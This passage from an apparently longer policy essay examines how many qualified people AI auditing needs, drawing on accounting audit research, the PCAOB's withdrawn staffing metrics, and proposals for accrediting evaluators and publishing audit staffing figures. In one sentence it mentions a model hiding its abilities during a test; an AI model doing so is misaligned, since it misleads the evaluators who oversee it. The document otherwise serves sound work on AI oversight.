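Stein and colleagues also estimated the staff needed by comparing nine existing audit regimes, most of them American. They counted the public employees who worked on audits in each industry and scaled that number to the US generative AI industry's 2024 revenue of $25 billion. Aviation, for instance, had about 29 such employees per billion dollars of revenue, which implies roughly 720 for AI. The table leaves out defence contractors, for which the data were incomplete, and online platforms, where the regulator was the European Commission.

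| Audit regime | Public staff | Staff if scaled to AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | under 30 |
| Radio devices | under 30 | under 30 |
| Accounting | under 30 | under 30 |

Governments did more of the auditing themselves in industries where a few companies dominated, accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive. Stein and colleagues thought advanced AI might share these features, and that if it did, a country like the United States could need hundreds of public auditors. These auditors would run the most sensitive model tests, while private firms would do most governance and security audits under public supervision.

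The researchers call these figures initial, rough approximations, and some rows of the table are weak. The nuclear estimate multiplies a count of 40 people by at least 30, which multiplies any error in the count by the same amount. The accounting row includes only two SEC employees, who oversee the PCAOB, and none of the PCAOB's own staff. Adding the PCAOB's 864 staff would raise the scaled figure for accounting to about 150. Checking the auditors can therefore take many people, even where private firms do all the audits.

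The AI industry has also grown since 2024. At ten times the revenue, aviation's ratio would imply 6,000 to 9,000 public auditors. That is hard to believe, because the amount of auditing work depends more on how many models developers release than on how many subscriptions they sell. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry size may be a poor guide to the demand for audits.

American policymakers have meanwhile given more of the work to private auditors. In addition to the White House accord, there is now an Illinois law that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers, the first state law to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028. It covers developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier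 AI* (2026). These audits check whether a developer complies with the law, so they may take far fewer than 10,000 hours, but they will draw on the same small group of people.

### When releases come together

The figure of 167 people is an average over the year. A field of that size would be badly short of people in some weeks, because testing windows can be very short. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists eight days for the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days for Claude Opus 4.6.

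If testers had to fit 2,000 hours into one 40-hour week, each release would need 50 people. After allowing for turnover, the 167 people do the work of about 150. Three releases in the same week would therefore occupy all of them, even if they dropped their research, training and company audits. If the 48 releases fell at random, this would happen in three or four weeks of the year. It would probably happen more often, since one company's launch can prompt another's. To test four releases at once without interrupting the company audits, the field would need about 265 people, almost 60 percent more than the average of 167.

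Lengthening the testing window costs far less than hiring more testers to cover the peak. If testers had four weeks for each release, each would need only 12 or 13 people at a time, and the same 150 could test 12 releases at once. Stan points out that the White House accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Auditors could therefore schedule their company audits around the launches, though a company could use the lack of a deadline to delay an unwelcome report.

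Accountants handle much sharper peaks in workload, though predictable ones. In Heo and colleagues' data, auditors were doing fieldwork at 20 Korean companies on 8 January 2015 and at 377 on 5 February.

### Why managers run out first

A field can have enough people in total but too few who can plan the tests and review the results. Suppose a quarter of all audit hours have to come from people with at least three years' experience. In the example, that means 44,000 hours, or about 42 people. If the field has 167 staff but only 20 are that experienced, it can complete about 84,000 hours of audits, less than half of what it needs, and hiring more beginners would not raise that total.

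Heo and colleagues expect accounting firms to run short at the same level, because auditors tend to leave three to six years after joining.

Fast growth makes the shortage worse. The table below assumes that the field has grown at a constant rate for years, hires only beginners, and loses 20 percent of staff at every experience level each year.

| Growth per year | Staff hired in the past year | Staff with three years' experience or more | Average experience |
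| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 51% | 4.0 years |
| 25% | 36% | 26% | 1.8 years |
| 50% | 47% | 15% | 1.1 years |
| 100% | 60% | 6% | 0.7 years |

A field that needs a quarter of its staff to be experienced can therefore grow by at most about 27 percent a year, and so needs almost three years to double. If it needed as large a share of experienced people as the Samsung audit, where 59 of the 110 auditors were seniors or managers, it could not grow at all by hiring beginners.

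The staffing formula also leaves out the output lost to training people hired to expand the field. Suppose a field of 84 people doubled to 167 all at once. If the field lost half a person-year of output for each of the 83 extra beginners, it would deliver only about 127,000 of the 176,000 hours in its first year. Those hours would probably also be of lower quality, since the factory auditors seemed to learn most in their first few years. Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more audits than the field can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners.

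### Where new auditors could come from

The field can grow faster if some recruits arrive with relevant experience. Brundage and colleagues think universities are a promising source, because many graduate students, postdocs and professors already have much of the technical skill and could use the extra income. They propose some additional training and accreditation, and would limit people who are not yet accredited to narrow tasks such as technical analysis. A postdoc who has run dozens of evaluations might be ready to supervise others within a year. But many academics also hope to work for AI companies, so recruiting them does not remove the conflict of interest.

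Accounting, law and security firms could supply people who know how to run an audit, and accountants have begun to enter the field. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in the idea that AI audits need professional auditors. But she also says neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

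With mixed teams, the field could get by with fewer people skilled in both audit management and AI evaluation. An audit manager from an accounting firm could take on some of the management work, keeping the plan, the records and the list of unanswered questions, while an experienced evaluator decided whether the tests were any good. However many accountants the firm sent, the team would still need someone who could recognise a broken test environment.

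Large firms also have the advantage of not depending on a few AI companies for their income. According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors in other industries may consider a client a threat to their independence if it supplies 10 or 15 percent of their fees. A firm whose only clients were the eight developers in the example would get an average of 12.5 percent of its fees from each, or an average of half from each if it audited only two of them.

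Former employees of AI companies know where problems are likely to be, but many own shares in the company they left. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of them would leave too few qualified auditors. They would let such people work on an audit if they disclose their shares, but would not let anyone with a direct stake in the company lead the audit. These former employees could then help with narrow technical questions, but they would not ease the shortage of lead auditors.

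Some qualified organisations may also avoid auditing because of the legal risk. A small auditor could be sued for far more than its fee if a developer's share price fell after a critical report. Brundage and colleagues think auditors might therefore decline to audit the riskiest systems, which most need checking. They want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as it does not leave victims with nobody to sue.

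Secondments, in which an organisation lends its staff for a limited time, could help in the busiest weeks. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a list of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance. The American bank supervisors who went to Dallas in 1986 got a lot done in six weeks, but they already did the same job in other districts. AI evaluators have few such colleagues to borrow, because they are all busy at once when launches cluster.

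Most people on secondment would therefore be new to the work. If newcomers take about six months to become useful, a six-month secondment ends just as they start to contribute. Evaluators would gain more by inviting the same people back for each busy period, preferably to test the same developer's models.

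## Rules on auditors' competence and disclosure of staffing

An evaluator may bring back the same experienced people for every busy period or send whoever is free, and readers of its report usually can't tell which. Regulators can address this in two ways. A minimum competence rule bars people who lack certain skills or qualifications from doing the work. A disclosure rule makes the auditor publish who did the work and how busy they were, and leaves clients and investors to decide how to respond.

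Accounting relies mainly on competence rules. Under QC 1000, the PCAOB's new quality-control standard, audit firms need policies to ensure that staff hold legally required licences and are competent in their assigned roles, including understanding the client's industry. The standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). The PCAOB has proposed dropping parts of it, such as a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

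Competence rules don't address workload. Everyone on a team can be licensed and well trained and still work 70 hours a week on too many clients.

### How the PCAOB planned to measure staffing

In November 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules to fill that gap. They would have required audit firms to publish staffing figures for each audit of a larger listed company and for the firm as a whole. The table simplifies the definitions in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024). "Staff" means auditors below the rank of manager.

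| Metric | Calculation | Who counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partner and manager involvement | Partners' and managers' hours ÷ total audit hours | The whole engagement team |
| Workload | Average hours worked per person in a quarter ÷ weeks in the quarter | Partners and managers |
| Training | Training hours in a year ÷ number of people | Partners, managers and staff |
| Experience | Years worked at any public accounting firm | The engagement partner and quality reviewer individually, with averages for other partners and for managers |
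| Industry experience | Years in the client's industry, or the number of people above a threshold | Years for the engagement partner and quality reviewer, and a count of other partners with at least five years and managers with at least three |
| Retention | People who kept the same position all year ÷ people in it at the start | Partners and managers across the firm |

Except for involvement and retention, the figures for a single audit cover only people who played a substantial part in it, plus the quality reviewer where noted in the table. A partner other than the engagement partner counts only after working at least ten hours on the audit. Managers and staff must work at least 40 hours, or 2 percent of the total hours if that is less. Firms would also have published the share of audit hours worked before the client's year-end, and their restatements over three years.

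Suppose an audit takes 6,500 hours. The engagement partner works 300 hours, a second partner works 100, four managers work 1,225 in total, and eight juniors work the remaining 4,875.

*involvement = (300 + 100 + 1,225) ÷ 6,500 = 25%*

Workload covers everything people do at work, including other clients, training and administration, but not holidays. In the last period it runs only until the auditor issues the report. If that takes ten weeks, and the engagement partner works 520 hours in that time while the second partner and the managers average 550, the figures are:

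*engagement partner's workload = 520 ÷ 10 = 52 hours a week*

*other partners' and managers' workload = 550 ÷ 10 = 55 hours a week*

The PCAOB's formula for retention treats promotions as if they had happened on the first day of the year, so a firm that promotes people early to replace those who leave, as many did after 2021, would report a higher rate than one that does not. In the PCAOB's own example, a firm starts the year with 204 managers. During the year 38 leave, two stop working on audits, five become partners, and 37 juniors become managers. The firm reports retaining 196 of 236 managers, or 83 percent. Without the newly promoted juniors, it would have retained 159 of 199, or 80 percent.

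### The people missing from the workload figure

If the eight juniors in the invented audit averaged 68 hours a week, the published figures would still be 52 and 55, and readers would have no sign that the people doing most of the testing were exhausted. Including the juniors in the second figure would raise it from 55 to 63.

The PCAOB's original proposal included junior staff in the workload metric. The board removed them to focus the metric on the senior people who decide whether the audit's main judgments are sound, and to reduce the data firms had to collect. But the SEC notice acknowledges research suggesting that heavy workloads affect partners less than juniors, and it cites the study by Christensen and colleagues in which the most junior team members' workloads accounted for the decline in audit quality.

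Neither reason is very convincing. Senior auditors can only judge the evidence that juniors have recorded. As for the trouble, the Board expected firms to produce workload figures from their existing timekeeping systems with little extra effort, and it still required training figures that cover juniors. But one commenter warned that many firms don't record non-client time in any detail, so the figures might have been rough.

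The Board also dropped a proposal to publish each audit team's retention and the average time its partners and managers had worked on that client. Firms pointed out that people change teams for reasons such as family leave, which a firm may not be free to explain. A single departure can also lower retention sharply in a small team, from 100 to 75 percent if one of four managers leaves. These are fair objections, but without the figures readers cannot see how well the team knows the client. The accounting studies give more support for the value of that knowledge than for the value of general experience, the measure that the Board kept.

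The measure of early work, which also has good support, did survive, both for single audits and for whole firms.

### Averages that are cheap to improve

One commenter warned that firms could raise their experience figures by having a few veterans work briefly on an audit. In the invented audit, suppose the second partner has 15 years' experience. If two partners with 35 years each put in ten hours, the minimum needed to be counted, the average for partners other than the engagement partner rises from 15 years to 28. Weighting each person's experience by hours, as the commenter suggested, would give an average of 18 years.

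The Board replied that weighting the average by hours would add unnecessary complexity. It thought other considerations, such as the need for industry knowledge, would limit firms' ability to choose staff to improve their figures, and that comparing figures over time would also help. This reply is weak because firms already record the hours, and the weighting takes one extra step in a spreadsheet.

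A figure based on hours is harder to inflate. The veterans' 20 extra hours would barely move partner and manager involvement from 25 percent. Another commenter pointed out that giving juniors the title of manager could also inflate the figure. Promoting two of the eight juniors would raise involvement to 44 percent without changing who did what. The Board had a better answer to this objection because its definitions depended on people's actual responsibilities, not their titles, although someone would have had to check those responsibilities.

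### Investors and audit firms

Investors wanted figures they could compare. Large audit firms already publish reports on their own quality, but an investor group found that the Big Four each calculate staff turnover differently. The group said investors treat these reports as marketing. Another commenter noted that shareholders who vote against an auditor mostly do so after a company's accounts have gone wrong, and that they might spot problems earlier if they had staffing figures. In a survey by a group linked to the audit firms, between 30 and 50 percent of investors rated almost every proposed metric "extremely helpful".

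Many of the larger firms accepted publishing some firm-wide figures but opposed publishing figures for single audits, mainly because they thought people would misread them. For example, a high share of partner hours may mean close supervision or an audit that ran into trouble. Firms preferred to discuss such figures privately with the client's audit committee, the directors who hire and oversee the auditor. An investor group objected that these directors depend on what the auditor tells them because they cannot watch the work.

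The Board would have let firms add an explanation of up to 1,000 characters to each figure. One firm said it might repeat, for every firm-wide figure, that no metric necessarily indicates audit quality, which would not help readers interpret any of the figures.

Cost was the other main complaint. WICPA's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules on firm and engagement metrics* (2025) reports that the AICPA, an accountants' body, warned that the rules could drive small and medium-sized firms out of auditing listed companies. Companies would then have fewer auditors to choose from, and the remaining auditors might be busier.

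Some commenters also doubted that investors would use the figures. The Board replied that many of the same commenters had expected earlier disclosures, including the engagement partner's name, to go unused or confuse people, yet people ran more than 333,000 searches of the resulting database in 2023. Those searches show that people are curious, but they don't show that people choose better auditors as a result. A stronger argument for the figures is that researchers could use them even if no investor understood them. Studies such as the one by Aobdia and colleagues currently depend on confidential data, and a public record of thousands of audits would let anyone check the results.

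### The withdrawal, and a narrower British rule

The metrics never took effect. They needed the SEC's approval, and the PCAOB withdrew them on 11 February 2025. The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules on Firm Reporting* (2025) gives no reason. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Yanks Firm Transparency Rules to Gain SEC Support* (2025) reports that the PCAOB had talked to the SEC, which Republicans controlled after the change of president, and wanted any final version to have the SEC's support.

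The AICPA called the PCAOB's decision to withdraw the proposed rules "the right one", according to the Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB withdraws proposed rules requiring extensive firm and engagement metrics*. *In a Win for Audit Firms, PCAOB Withdraws Transparency Rules* (Ho, 2025) reports that Lynn Turner, a former chief accountant of the SEC, said the PCAOB had short-changed investors again. Turner noted that a Treasury advisory committee had recommended such rules in 2008. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the Board, thought the proposed rules were "almost certainly dead".

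The PCAOB could still revive the metrics. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* has listed them as a research project, which could lead to a new rule, guidance or just more research. The plans for the rest of 2026 that Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026) summarised in May did not include them. But in June the PCAOB asked the public about its priorities, including whether to return to the metrics (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*, 2026). It has since updated its agendas (Hagy, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*, 2026), but US audit firms still do not have to publish the figures.

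Britain chose a narrower version. The Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, announced that from June 2025 it would require firms with at least 20 audits of "public interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, to publish ten metrics across five areas, including resource planning and people management. All ten describe the firm as a whole, which avoids most of the objections that American firms raised. But investors learn nothing about the team that audited a particular company. That drawback would matter less for a small AI evaluator, because at an organisation with 35 people, readers can infer a good deal about any one team's workload from the average for the whole staff.

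### Competence rules in AI

The EU published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Examples of suitable qualifications include a doctorate, a record of publications, the design of a widely used evaluation, and three years of relevant work. Developers also promise to give these teams adequate time, computing power and staff.

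Outside evaluators must also be adequately qualified, but a developer that looks early enough and finds no qualified evaluators can go ahead without them. That exception could matter a great deal because the field is so short of people.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard also published in 2025, sets competence and other requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for handling AI. A certifier could be good at checking these procedures without being able to tell whether a model was hiding its abilities during a test.

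AEF-1 comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. It mainly covers the conditions for an outside evaluation, such as independence, access and openness about how the evaluators worked. Good evaluators need these conditions, but meeting them doesn't show that an evaluator is competent.

American laws require less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but not how many people those evaluators assigned or for how long. New York City's rules on hiring tools require an independent auditor to be impartial but not to have any particular expertise. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so the state has time to ask for staffing figures too.

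### Accrediting AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want evaluators and others in the field to set up a tiered accreditation programme with endorsements for specialties. Someone might qualify to test a model's hacking abilities, for instance, without qualifying to lead an audit of a whole company. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of the number and quality of audits and auditors. Published figures on capacity would help a government avoid requiring more audits than the field can do well.

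Their "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would write its own standards, but the government would have final approval, which they think would give it legitimacy. The risk is that a change of government can stop the standards, as happened with the PCAOB's metrics after investors and advisory groups had pressed for such disclosures for more than 15 years. An accreditation body run by the field itself could make staffing disclosures a condition of membership without outside approval, but it could not force auditors to join.

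Requiring credentials can also exclude capable people, such as young testers with plenty of practice but no doctorate. A slow accreditation process could keep them out while admitting people whose expertise is ten years old. The factory audits, in which graduate degrees made no significant difference, give this worry some support. A strict rule would also worsen the shortage of auditors and might favour large consulting firms that can handle the paperwork.

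Supporters of accreditation can reply that tiers let newcomers do narrow tasks under supervision while they work towards a higher level. This only partly answers the objection, because newcomers still need a fair way to move up. A practical test would be better than a list of degrees. Suppose candidates read transcripts that contain ten planted problems and must find at least six to pass. Someone who normally catches 70 percent of such problems would pass 85 percent of the time, and someone who catches 40 percent would pass 17 percent. With 30 planted problems and a pass mark of 17, the pass rates become 96 and 5 percent. The test would also need many harmless transcripts, to count false alarms.

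A test like this suits people who read transcripts. Designing one for lead auditors would be harder, because they have to decide what to test and stand up to the developer.

### Staffing figures for an AI audit report

An audit report could include a short table of staffing figures without revealing anything secret about the model. The entries below are invented, for a 2,000-hour audit of one release by a lead auditor, two managers and five testers.

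| Disclosure | Example | Evidence for including it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hours by rank | Lead 160, managers 540, testers 1,300 | Aobdia and colleagues linked middle managers' time to more effective audits |
| Testers' workload in the busiest week | 58 hours on average; two of the five also tested another system | Christensen and colleagues found that overloaded juniors did the most harm |
| People who have audited this developer before | Three of eight | Christensen and colleagues found better audits where more of the team returned |
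| Specialists in the main risk, by rank | One manager and one tester | Cahan and colleagues found better audits with specialists at both senior and junior levels |
| Timing | 45% of hours before the final model arrived; nine working days with it | Heo and colleagues found that early work reduced the harm from busy periods |
| Planted problems caught | 14 of 20, with three false alarms in 40 harmless transcripts | It measures detection directly |

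The first five rows rest on accounting studies, most of which cannot prove that staffing caused the difference in quality. Adding the rows into a single score would be a mistake. They are more useful for identifying unusual audits to ask about, which is how the PCAOB expected people to use its metrics.

The last row is the most informative but also quite imprecise. If the readers catch 14 of 20 planted problems, their true detection rate for such problems could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 percent. An evaluator that repeated the exercise in every audit would have a much better estimate after a year.

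The table avoids some of the weaknesses in the PCAOB's version. It shows managers' hours separately from the lead auditor's, includes the most junior people, and omits averages, which a veteran could raise by working on the audit for a day. Auditors could still add a sentence or two to explain any figure that would otherwise mislead. For example, the managers' hours might be high because a test environment broke and they had to help rebuild it.

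Privacy is a bigger problem in AI evaluation than in accounting. If an evaluator discloses that two of its five testers were busy, colleagues could easily work out which two. The evaluator could publish totals for each rank and give the individual records, in confidence, to the body that accredits it. The developer should be able to correct factual errors about dates and access, but it has no good reason to edit how the evaluator describes its own staff.

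Evaluators could start publishing these figures before any law requires it. A company that names an outside auditor to meet the White House deadline could ask for them in the first contract. The figures would need some checking, because testers who know that long hours look bad may underreport them. A simple way to check would be to compare timesheets with login records from the test environment.
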